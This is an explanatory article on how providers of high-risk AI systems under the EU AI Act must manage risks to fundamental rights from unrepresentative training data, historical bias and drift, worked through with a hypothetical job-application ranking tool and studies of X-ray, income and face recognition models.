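# Risk scenarios for high-risk AI under the EU AI Act: unrepresentative data, inherited bias and drift

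## What must the provider of a high-risk AI system do about risks to people's rights?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. The Act bans a few practices, places strict requirements on systems it classes as high-risk, sets transparency rules for some others, such as chatbots and image generators, and sets no rules for most AI.

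Most of the duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, roughly the organisation that develops it. The provider has to find out how the system could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, reduce those risks to an acceptable level, and keep checking for them once customers are using the system. Engineers have long experience of doing this for physical safety, but risks to rights are harder to manage. Someone wrongly refused a job, a loan or a benefit usually sees only the refusal, so the error is hard to detect, and it may repeatedly affect the same group of people. Such errors can arise because the training data do not match the people the system assesses, because the data record past biased decisions, or because the world changes after release.

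### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. One is through product safety law. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives toys and medical devices as examples.

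The other route depends on what the system is for. *Annex III* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Only certain uses within each area count. In hiring, the list covers systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. In lending, it covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. Systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or whose benefits to cut or reclaim, are also high-risk. In policing, the list includes systems that estimate someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime or judge how reliable a piece of evidence is. It also includes systems that estimate whether a person will offend,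 unless the estimate rests on profiling alone, in which case Article 5 bans them.

The recitals, the numbered explanations that open an EU law, give the reasons for these choices. *Recital 57* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) states that hiring systems can affect careers, livelihoods and workers' rights. *Recital 58* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) states that people who apply for benefits typically depend on them and are "in a vulnerable position in relation to the responsible authorities".

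Article 6(3) makes exceptions for systems in these areas that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, lists as exempt software that schedules interviews and software that checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register. A tool that scores and ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. An Annex III system cannot use these exceptions if it profiles people, which means evaluating personal aspects such as performance at work through automated processing of personal data. A provider that relies on an exception must document its reasoning before release and register the system. The Commission's examples are useful guidance, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk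 AI* (2026) are not binding and leave authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the EU.

### An example: the tool that ranks job applications

Suppose a company develops software that ranks job applications and sells it under its own name to employers in several EU countries. The company is a provider under the European Commission's *Article 3*, which defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it. Each employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and so is a bank that scores loan applicants with bought software. An employer that builds a ranking tool for its own recruiters, under its own name, is both provider and deployer.

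The provider trained the example tool on 10,000 old applications from one country. Of these, 9,500 (95%) came from people in group A and 500 (5%) from people in group B. The groups could be an ethnic majority and an ethnic minority, or any other two groups that equality law protects. Where employers now use the tool, 30% of applicants belong to group B, six times the share in the training data.

Every application in the training data carries a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here the label is the recruiter's decision to interview or reject the applicant. Training adjusts the model until its scores match those decisions as closely as possible, and the tool then applies the same pattern to new applicants. The provider would rather have predicted who does the job well, but it had no record of that, least of all for rejected applicants. It therefore used the recruiter's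 decision as a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for another. Inputs such as a postcode, the name of a school or a gap in a CV can also be proxies for ethnicity or sex, so a model may treat groups differently even though the provider has deleted both from the data.

Whether it does so becomes visible in group error rates, which count the tool's mistakes separately for each group. The rate that matters most to a job applicant is the false rejection rate, the share of qualified people whom the system wrongly turns down. Take an employer with 1,000 applicants, 700 from group A and 300 from group B, and suppose that half of each group could do the job. The employer interviews everyone above a certain score. With invented but plausible numbers, the outcome might be this:

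| | Qualified applicants | Wrongly turned down | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 350 | 35 | 10% |
| Group B | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| Everyone | 500 | 80 | 16% |

An employer who sees only the 16% cannot tell that a qualified person from group B is three times as likely to lose out. The calculation also assumes that someone knows who was qualified. Recruiters' past decisions cannot establish this if those decisions may have been unfair.

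### The rights most exposed

DATUREX's *Recital 48* lists more than a dozen rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that bear on whether a system is high-risk. Four of them are especially at risk when a system scores or ranks people.

For the example tool, the first right to consider is non-discrimination. EU equality law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability or age. A tool that subtracted points for belonging to group B would discriminate directly. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. For example,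 marking down every gap in a CV would put women at a disadvantage if they more often take time out to care for children, and the employer would then have to justify the rule. Neither form requires an intention to discriminate. The distinction is not always clear when a decision relies on a proxy for a protected characteristic. For instance, the Court of Justice treats refusing to hire someone because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination, since only women can become pregnant.

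The right to data protection is at risk because every application contains personal data. A provider that wants to measure error rates by ethnicity or health also needs data on those traits, which Article 4a of the Act now allows it to process only under strict conditions.

The right to good administration concerns decisions by public authorities, so it matters more for an AI system used to decide benefit claims than for a private employer's hiring tool. It includes the right to be heard before an adverse decision, to see one's file and to receive reasons. An official who cannot explain the system's score will struggle to give meaningful reasons for a decision based on it.

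People can use their right to an effective remedy only if they know there is something to contest. EU and national law already provide remedies, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 170*, and anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may also complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. But an applicant who receives a standard rejection cannot see how the tool scored other applicants. The provider is often the only party able to compare results across groups, which is a good reason for the law to require it to do so.

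### Article 9: managing the risks

Article 9 requires the provider to establish a risk management system, document it, and run it throughout the AI system's life. "Risk" has a defined meaning here: the probability of harm combined with its severity. In the European Commission's *Article 9*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, paragraph 2 sets out four steps:

- **(a) Identify and analyse.** The provider looks for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when deployers use the system for its intended purpose. For the ranking tool, one entry would be that qualified applicants from group B rank too low.
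- **(b) Estimate and evaluate.** The provider works out how large the risks are, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. An employer who rejects everyone below the cut-off without opening their applications, although the instructions call for a human to read them, would be a case of misuse that anyone could foresee.
- **(c) Evaluate what use reveals.** Once the tool is on the market, the provider examines other risks that emerge from post-market monitoring, the collection of data on a released system under Article 72.
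- **(d) Adopt measures.** The provider takes "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks from step (a).

Read strictly, step (d) does not cover risks that only misuse or monitoring reveals. This gap is probably harmless. The process is iterative, so a risk found through monitoring becomes a known risk the next time the provider goes through step (a). Paragraph 5 also requires providers to reduce the risks they have identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2.

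Paragraph 5 also ranks the measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce a risk through design, as far as is technically feasible, for example by using other data or another label. For risks that design cannot eliminate, the provider adds controls, such as having a recruiter read every application that falls just below the cut-off. Finally, the provider gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. It might tell an employer, for example, that nobody has tested the tool on applicants from the employer's country. Such a warning takes little effort to write, which is presumably why the article does not let a provider start with one. The risk that remains is the residual risk, and it has to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall. Article 9 does not define "acceptable", and the European standards that might help are mostly still in draft.

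The provider must test the system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance. For the ranking tool, a provider might decide that the false rejection rates of groups A and B can differ by no more than five percentage points, and that the test must be large enough to show this with 95% confidence. The order matters because a provider that chooses its threshold after seeing the results can always find one that the tool passes. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

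Under paragraph 3, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development or design, or by providing adequate technical information. If an employer advertises its vacancies only where people from group B are unlikely to see them, few of them will apply, however well the tool ranks those who do. The provider can warn about this but can do little to prevent it through the tool's design.

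### Article 10: getting the data right

Article 10 covers the data that the provider uses to fit the model (training data), to tune it (validation data) and to check it independently before release (testing data). The 2026 amendments did not change paragraphs 2 to 4.

Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 10* lists what the provider's data practices must address. Some items are record-keeping: the design choices, where the data came from, why they were first collected, and how the provider labelled, cleaned and combined them. The provider must also assess whether it has enough suitable data, identify any gaps that prevent compliance, and work out how to close them. It must also state its assumptions, in particular about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The provider of the ranking tool would have to write down its assumption that a recruiter's decision measures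 an applicant's suitability, and others could then dispute it.

The same paragraph requires the provider to examine the data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. It singles out cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, creating a feedback loop. If employers hire the people whom the tool ranks highly, and the provider then retrains the tool on those hires, the new training data reflects the tool's earlier rankings but is treated as fresh evidence. According to Recital 67, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, some biases come from historical data and tend to increase gradually, amplifying existing discrimination.

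Paragraph 3 requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors, all in view of the intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties with regard to the people on whom deployers will use the system. A provider may meet these requirements with a combination of data sets, so one data set can make up for gaps in another. Paragraph 4 requires the data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional features of the setting where the system will operate, to the extent that the intended purpose requires.

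Article 3 defines more than sixty terms, but not "representative" or "bias", so it doesn't settle how representative the data must be. The provider can, however, determine the system's intended purpose, because Article 3 ties it to the provider's own instructions, technical documentation and sales materials. If a brochure offers the ranking tool to employers in five countries, the intended purpose covers applicants in all five, and the data have to suit them. The example tool's 10,000 applications all come from one country, so the mismatch is visible before anyone runs a test.

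### When the duties apply

None of these requirements binds providers yet. Under the original Act, they would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include the ranking tool, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of Annex I. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the Official Journal records the Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June.

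The legislators said the reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a legal scholar's critique (Raposo, 2026), calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. That seems a fair description of the changes to Articles 9 and 10, since the core duties are the same and providers just have longer to prepare for them.

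Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the first unit of a given type and model was on the market in time, later units are exempt too, so a provider that sells the ranking tool to one employer in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged tool to others. Systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rule spares providers from rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason not to improve a flawed one if the improvement would be a significant design change. Equality law and data protection law still apply in the meantime.

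### Three risk scenarios

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, and concluded that many in the field of high-risk AI cannot systematically assess or mitigate risks to rights. The interviews cannot show what share of providers is unprepared, but they suggest that providers need more guidance than a legal instruction to "identify risks".

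A more workable approach is to write each risk down as a risk scenario, a chain of events that leads from a hazard through a hazardous situation to harm. In product safety, where these terms come from, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a frayed cable. The hazardous situation arises when somebody reaches for the cable, and the harm is the electric shock. In the ranking tool, the hazard is a flaw in the model or its data. The hazardous situation arises when an employer relies on a flawed score for a real applicant. The harm is the lost chance of a job, and also discrimination if the flaw disadvantages one group. Separating these steps lets a provider estimate how likely each one is and decide where to interrupt the chain.

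Three such chains matter for the example tool:

- **Unrepresentative data:** the training data contain too few people like those whom the tool will judge, its scores for them are unreliable, and employers turn away qualified applicants from group B.
- **Historical bias:** recruiters used to reject qualified people from group B, the model learns to predict those rejections, and employers who follow its ranking repeat them.
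- **Drift:** the tool works well at release, but then the applicants, the jobs or the way people write CVs change, and employers go on relying on scores that have become wrong.

The provider has to find each of the three flaws in a different way. Counting applications from each group is enough to suggest that the data are unrepresentative, for example if group B makes up 5% of applications in training and 30% in use, and Article 10(3) and (4) require the provider to check for this. Counting cannot reveal historical bias, because the bias is in the labels. If the provider collected 3,000 applications from group B instead of 500, it would still have 3,000 unfair labels. It therefore has to question the assumption that a recruiter's decision measures suitability, which Article 10(2) requires it to state. Drift happens after release, so the provider cannot find it in the release data and can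 detect it only through the monitoring in step (c) of Article 9(2).

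## How does training data that does not match the affected population cause harm?

A model trained mostly on one group tends to make more mistakes about everyone else. The example tool may fail qualified applicants from group B for several reasons, one of which follows directly from the quantity that training minimises.

### Why training favours the majority

Training adjusts the model so that its average error, measured against the labels, falls. If the data contain two groups, that average is a weighted sum:

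$$E = w_A E_A + w_B E_B$$

Here $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the average errors on each group, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the groups' shares of the training data. For the example tool, $E = 0.95\,E_A + 0.05\,E_B$.

Suppose an adjustment would lower the error on group A by 1 percentage point and raise it on group B by 10 points. The average changes by −0.95 + 0.50 = −0.45 points, so training makes the adjustment. It would do so for any increase below 19 points on group B, because group A has 19 times as many applications in the training data. With the 70/30 mix that employers now see, the same adjustment would raise the average by 2.3 points, and training would not make it. This can happen without anyone preferring group A, because training counts every application equally.

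The two groups compete in this way only if the model cannot fit both at once. A flexible model may have enough information to learn a separate pattern for each group, in which case both errors can fall and the weights matter much less. The model still has to learn group B's pattern from only 500 applications, though. Giving those applications more weight can make the model favour group B where the two patterns conflict, but it adds no information about group B.

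### What the average hides

Providers often set aside part of their original data for testing, so the test data has the same mix of people as the training data. Suppose that equal shares of groups A and B are qualified, and that the tool wrongly rejects 8% of qualified applicants from group A and 24% from group B (slightly lower rates than in the earlier table).

| | Test data (95% A, 5% B) | In use (70% A, 30% B) |
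|---|---|---|
| Contribution of group A | 0.95 × 8% = 7.6% | 0.70 × 8% = 5.6% |
| Contribution of group B | 0.05 × 24% = 1.2% | 0.30 × 24% = 7.2% |
| Overall false rejection rate | 8.8% | 12.8% |
| Group B's share of wrongful rejections | 14% | 56% |

The same model wrongly rejects 8.8% of qualified applicants in the provider's test and 12.8% when employers use it. If an employer has 1,000 applicants and half of them are qualified, the tool wrongly rejects 64 people, 36 of them from group B. In a test set of 1,000 applications with the old mix, only six of the people wrongly rejected would be from group B, which is easy to overlook.

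A provider that knew both group rates would have needed only an estimate of who would apply to calculate the 12.8% before release. The 8.8% alone would not have been enough. The calculation also assumes that the group rates stay the same when the tool moves to a new country, and they may not.

The calculation also doesn't show why the tool does worse on group B. The data may contain too few cases of the group, come from a different place, or record the group badly. Or the provider may be using one model for groups for which the same input means different things. Collecting more applications from group B would help with some of these causes much more than with others.

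### Too few cases

The cleanest evidence that the mix of training data matters comes from chest X-rays. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained neural networks to detect 14 diseases, using a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. They varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. The number of images stayed the same, and men and women had equal numbers of cases of each disease. They repeated this with 20 random splits and tested the models on men and women separately. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it.

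Models trained only on images of men performed worse on women than models trained only on images of women, and vice versa. Even when the smaller group made up 25% of the training data, average performance on that group was significantly lower than with balanced data. But balanced models did not perform significantly differently from models trained entirely on the sex being tested. So the experiment detected no loss in performance on men when half of their images were replaced with images of women. The results held for two other network designs and a second image collection.

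This makes sense if an extra case from a large group teaches the model very little, while one from a small group still teaches it a lot. *Representation Matters* (2021) derives a similar result from a mathematical model of how error falls as a group's data grow. If the groups are equally hard to learn, the training set with the lowest average error contains more of a small group than its share of the population. For the ranking tool, this would mean taking more than 30% of the training applications from group B, even if the provider cared only about average error.

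The X-ray experiment can't show how large the effect would be in hiring, because men's and women's bodies look different on an X-ray, while how much CVs differ depends on the groups being compared.

### A different place or setting

Training data can contain the right share of each group and still come from the wrong place. In German schools a 1 is the best grade, while in Polish schools it is a fail. A model that learned from German applications to reward a 1 would favour the weakest Polish applicants. Someone would probably catch that mistake, but differences in job titles or in how people describe their achievements are harder to spot.

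In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used US census survey data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, training models on one state and testing them on the other 49. They measured accuracy and how much more often a model predicted a high income for one racial group than for another. Both measures varied substantially between states and could rise or fall. When the researchers adjusted models to predict high incomes equally often for both groups in the training state, the gap could reappear in other states. Researchers still test newer models this way. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), for example, includes a transfer from Arizona to Massachusetts.

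US states share a main language, a currency and much of their law. EU countries have less in common, so the differences are probably larger for a tool sold across several of them.

That is an inference, because Ding and colleagues used only US data and noted a lack of comparable data for other countries. Whether or not it holds, a system that performs well in one country still needs to be tested in another.

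### One model for groups that differ

The same input can also mean different things for different groups within one country. A two-year gap in a CV might be a weak sign that someone in group A struggled to keep a job. If many people in group B are migrants, the same gap may be the time they spent waiting for an authority to recognise a foreign diploma. A model that applies one penalty to every gap learns the size of that penalty mostly from group A. More data from group B would shift the penalty towards a compromise, which could still be wrong for both groups. The model would do better if the penalty could depend on whether the person has a foreign diploma.

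Ding and colleagues compared one national model for predicting income with separate models for each US state. The separate models were more accurate (82.8% against 81.7%), and the gap between the shares of white and Black people predicted to earn over $50,000 was smaller (16.9 percentage points against 17.7). These gains are small, but each state model was trained on far less data. A provider could fit a separate model for each country. Separate models for ethnic groups would be legally much riskier, because they could amount to direct discrimination.

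### Worse measurement

Training data can include many people from a group and still record their details poorly. For example, software that reads CVs may fail to extract foreign qualifications, so an applicant's degree is missing from the data the model receives.

In face recognition, the way photos are taken can affect which groups face more errors. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), using 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. One error they counted was the false negative, a failure to recognise that two photos show the same person. In US police photos, white and African American people had the lowest false negative rates. In photos from border crossings, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.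 The researchers attributed this to image quality, because the police photos came from a set-up designed to work well across races, while the border photos fell short of the usual standards.

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, poor lighting can under-expose dark skin, and a camera that nobody adjusts for height photographs very tall or short people at an angle. Better lighting would probably do more to fix the under-exposure than adding many more photos from the same booth.

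### What tests of face recognition have found

Much of the public debate about differences in error rates between groups began with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that classify a person's gender from a photo. On a test set balanced by gender and skin type, error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two existing benchmarks, so a system could score well on them while often misclassifying darker-skinned women.

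The study tested finished products, so it could not establish that training data caused the gap. IBM's later retraining of its model suggests that the data contributed. According to Ding and colleagues, IBM used a more diverse set of images and reported a tenfold drop in errors for darker-skinned women. However, that figure is IBM's own, and the company may have changed other things at the same time.

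The 2019 NIST study examined how well algorithms recognise a person, which is a different task from classifying gender. The largest gaps between groups were in false positives, where an algorithm matches photos of two different people. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor below 3. On good-quality photos, false positives were most common for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China reversed this pattern, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces.

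Developers in China plausibly train on more East Asian faces, and NIST now lists under-representation in training data as a possible cause of false positive gaps. But the 2019 study did not examine training data, and Grother said at the time that it did not explore causes, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics*.

Accuracy has improved a great deal since then, but the gaps remain. Grother (2026), in the June slides *Face Recognition*, reports that false match rates still depend on demographics for most algorithms that developers submit to NIST. One algorithm returned a false match in 1 of 16 searches for East Asian women, against about 1 in 1,300 for East European men. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, describes the September results in similar terms. The gaps are not inevitable,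 since even in 2019 a few highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives across demographic groups.

Grother's slides also contain a calculation similar to the one for the ranking tool. A database holds 20,000 people from one group, whose false match rate is 1 in 100,000 per comparison, and 80,000 from another, whose rate is 1 in 10 million. If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom are in the database, the expected number of false matches is 200 for the first group and 8 for the second. The first group accounts for 96% of the false matches, although it makes up a fifth of the database.

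### The British police tests

Some of the most detailed recent figures from Europe concern software that UK police use to identify unknown suspects from custody photos. The AI Act does not bind UK police, but its Annex III covers biometrics. Police run about 25,000 searches a month across some 19 million images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software with photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photos. The database held about 30,000 photos of men and 30,000 of women from each of three ethnic groups, so an unbalanced database cannot explain the results. The table shows how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned a false match. The threshold is the similarity score that a face must exceed for the software to return it.

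| | Threshold 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| *Correct person found, when in the database (everyone)* | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

The 5.5% figure for Black people at a threshold of 0.8 is an average across men and women, and the rate for Black women is almost 10%. A provider that checks ethnicity and sex separately can miss this kind of problem.

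Raising the threshold removes false matches but also loses correct ones, and the losses differ between groups too. At 0.9 the software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers, 91.3% of the white volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers. At 0.85, the laboratory judged the differences in false matches not statistically significant, but with only 401 volunteers, this is fairly weak evidence that no difference exists.

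People in the database who resemble the suspect are at risk of a false match, so who is at risk depends partly on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7, assuming that the mix of people searched for matched the mix of people arrested. Black women's share of the false top matches fell to 9%, from 37% when all groups were searched for equally often. But they made up only about 1% of the arrests in that calculation, so their share of the false matches was still roughly nine times their share of the arrests.

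Whether a false match harms anyone depends on what officers do with it. The Home Office says that trained staff check every result and that police need other evidence before they act. However, Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story, reports that in November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know this, and that in a few cases officers had relied too heavily on a match. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully argued for keeping one they knew was biased.

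The Home Office has since bought a replacement. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) states that the new algorithm, from the company Idemia, can search accurately at settings with no significant demographic variation.

### Why balanced data can still leave a gap

In the X-ray experiment, balancing the data was enough to bring each sex up to the level of a model trained on that sex alone. Ding and colleagues found a less encouraging result with income data when they compared a model trained on 49,531 records from 1994 with one trained on about 1.6 million records from 2018. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the older model missed 42.0% of white people and 53.5% of Black people, while the newer one missed 33.5% and 48.3%. The miss rate fell for both groups, but the gap between them grew from 11.5 to 14.8 points. The comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size, because $50,000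 was a much higher income in 1994 than in 2018, but it does show that a large, carefully collected sample can leave a wide gap.

Ding and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of task. In face recognition, the image usually contains the answer, so enough good data can push the error towards zero for everyone. In predicting income from a few facts about a person's job and education, even the best possible model makes mistakes, because those facts do not determine income. If the outcome is also more common in some groups than in others, those mistakes are spread unevenly across the groups.

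The ranking tool can illustrate this if the groups are no longer assumed to be equally qualified. Suppose unequal access to training has left 500 of 1,000 applicants qualified in group A and 320 of 1,000 in group B. The provider has plenty of data on both groups, and the labels are accurate. The tool sorts applications into "strong" and "weak". In both groups, 80% of strong applications and 20% of weak ones come from qualified people, so a rating indicates the same chance of being qualified in either group. Employers interview only the applicants rated strong.

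| | Rated strong | Rated weak | Qualified people rated weak | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 500 | 100 of 500 | 20% |
| Group B | 200 | 800 | 160 of 320 | 50% |

Better information about each applicant would change this result, but more CVs of the same kind would not, because the tool already uses all the information they contain. If a work sample let the tool distinguish between applicants more accurately, so that 95% of strong and 5% of weak applicants were qualified, the false rejection rates would fall to 5% for group A and 11% for group B.

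## How can a provider test whether data are representative enough, and repair the gaps?

Article 10(3) requires "sufficiently representative" data but sets no number, so the provider of the ranking tool must decide what the phrase means for its product before testing the data. It could mean that each group's share of the data matches its share of the deployment population, so that if 30% of applicants belong to group B, 30% of the applications in the data come from that group. It could also mean that the data contain enough cases from each group for a reliable estimate, whatever the group's share, or that the data let the system work adequately for every group.

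Researchers also use "representative" in different ways. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) examined 108 papers that presented new data sets at a machine learning conference in 2021. In 61% of them, the authors appealed to coverage, meaning that the data included the relevant kinds of case. In only 14% did they describe their data as a miniature of the population.

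### When the meanings conflict

If 1% of applicants are deaf, a test set of 1,000 applications with the same proportions as the applicant pool contains ten deaf applicants. Perhaps five of them are qualified, and an error rate based on five people is almost useless. The provider can measure the rate by adding 400 more deaf applicants, but the test set then no longer matches the applicant pool.

Matching shares and large numbers do not guarantee adequate performance, because the CVs may contain too little information. Data with the wrong shares can also work well. In the X-ray experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues, models whose training data were half women did not do detectably worse on men.

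The conflict is fairly easy to resolve for test data. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues argue in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) that a test set must represent the people on whom deployers will use the system, or its scores will not indicate real performance. A provider can still include extra applicants from group B if it measures each group's error rate separately and then combines the rates using the 70/30 mix that employers see. The choice is harder for training data, because the mix affects what the model learns.

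### How lawyers read the phrase

The recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, contain the fullest official explanation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, the requirement covers labels as well as inputs, and providers should pay "specific attention to the mitigation of possible biases" that could lead to discrimination.

Legal scholars mostly stress how much room the wording leaves for interpretation. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that the draft's seemingly strict data criteria had to be met only "sufficiently" and in view of the intended purpose. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes "sufficiently representative" as an attempt by the European Parliament to narrow the duty, and warns against letting providers interpret vague terms as they see fit. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of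 how well language models judge compliance, legal experts scored descriptions of AI systems. One expert thought a system probably broke Article 10, partly because its provider had treated some regions as stand-ins for others known to be different. The expert still did not give the lowest score, because the article has "few brightline requirements".

European standards may eventually help. In June 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlined the drafts on data and bias, with the note "help welcomed" next to the heading for measures of bias. Davenport was convenor of the working group responsible for the drafts.

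Adequate performance for each group seems the best reading of the text, because Article 10(3) ties the data to the intended purpose and the people concerned, and recital 67 ties them to preventing discrimination. But it cannot be the whole meaning, because a system can fail a group for reasons that no data set would fix, and Article 15 separately requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". A cautious provider would therefore document the shares, the number of cases and the error rates.

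### Comparing the data with the applicants

The provider first needs to define the deployment population. For the ranking tool, this is the people who apply for the kinds of job it covers in the countries where the provider sells it. Employers' records and labour statistics can give a rough estimate of this population's make-up. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can prove that a sample matches a population whose make-up is unknown, but a range may be enough. If group B's share is between 20% and 40%, and the false rejection rates are 8% for group A and 24% for group B, the overall rate is between 11.2% and 14.4%.

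The provider can then compare its data with that population. The EU's aviation regulator expects to use statistical goodness-of-fit tests for this, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). The common chi-squared test adds up the squared differences between actual and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The ranking tool's 10,000 applications include 500 from group B and 9,500 from group A, while a matching sample would include 3,000 and 7,000. The result is 2,976, and anything above 3.84 counts as a mismatch at the usual 5% level. However, with 10,000 applications, even a group B share of 31% instead of 30% would fail, with a result of 4.8. The size of the difference is therefore more informative than whether the data pass the test.

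The aviation procedure checks one characteristic at a time, which is risky when the data describe people. A set of 10,000 applications could be 30% from group B and 50% from women, as intended, and still contain only 300 women from group B instead of about 1,500.

Next, the provider measures errors for each group and for combinations such as women in group B. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to report accuracy for the specific groups concerned. The test applications should come from the countries where employers will use the tool. Each person's applications should all go into either the training data or the test data, so that the model is not tested on people whose applications it was trained on. Someone also has to determine which applicants were qualified without simply copying recruiters' past decisions.

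### How many people a test needs

A measured error rate depends partly on who happened to be in the test. The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate $p$ measured on $n$ people is approximately:

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 qualified applicants from group B and a measured false rejection rate of 24%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 percentage points on either side of the measured rate. If the provider repeated the test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

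| Qualified group B applicants in the test | 95% interval around a measured 24% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 12% to 36% |
| 100 | 16% to 32% |
| 250 | 19% to 29% |
| 780 | 21% to 27% |

Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way requires about 780 qualified people, or some 1,560 applicants if half are qualified. The original data contain only 500 applications from group B, 250 of them from qualified people. If the provider set aside a random fifth of the data for testing, it would have about 50 qualified people from group B. If it tested on all 500 applications, it would have none left from that group for training.

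Testing combinations of groups requires even more people. Two ethnic groups, two sexes and three age bands give 12 combinations. If each had an error rate near 24%, measuring every rate to within 3 percentage points would take about 9,400 qualified people in total. Few providers will manage that, so most will have to choose which combinations matter most and report wide intervals for the rest.

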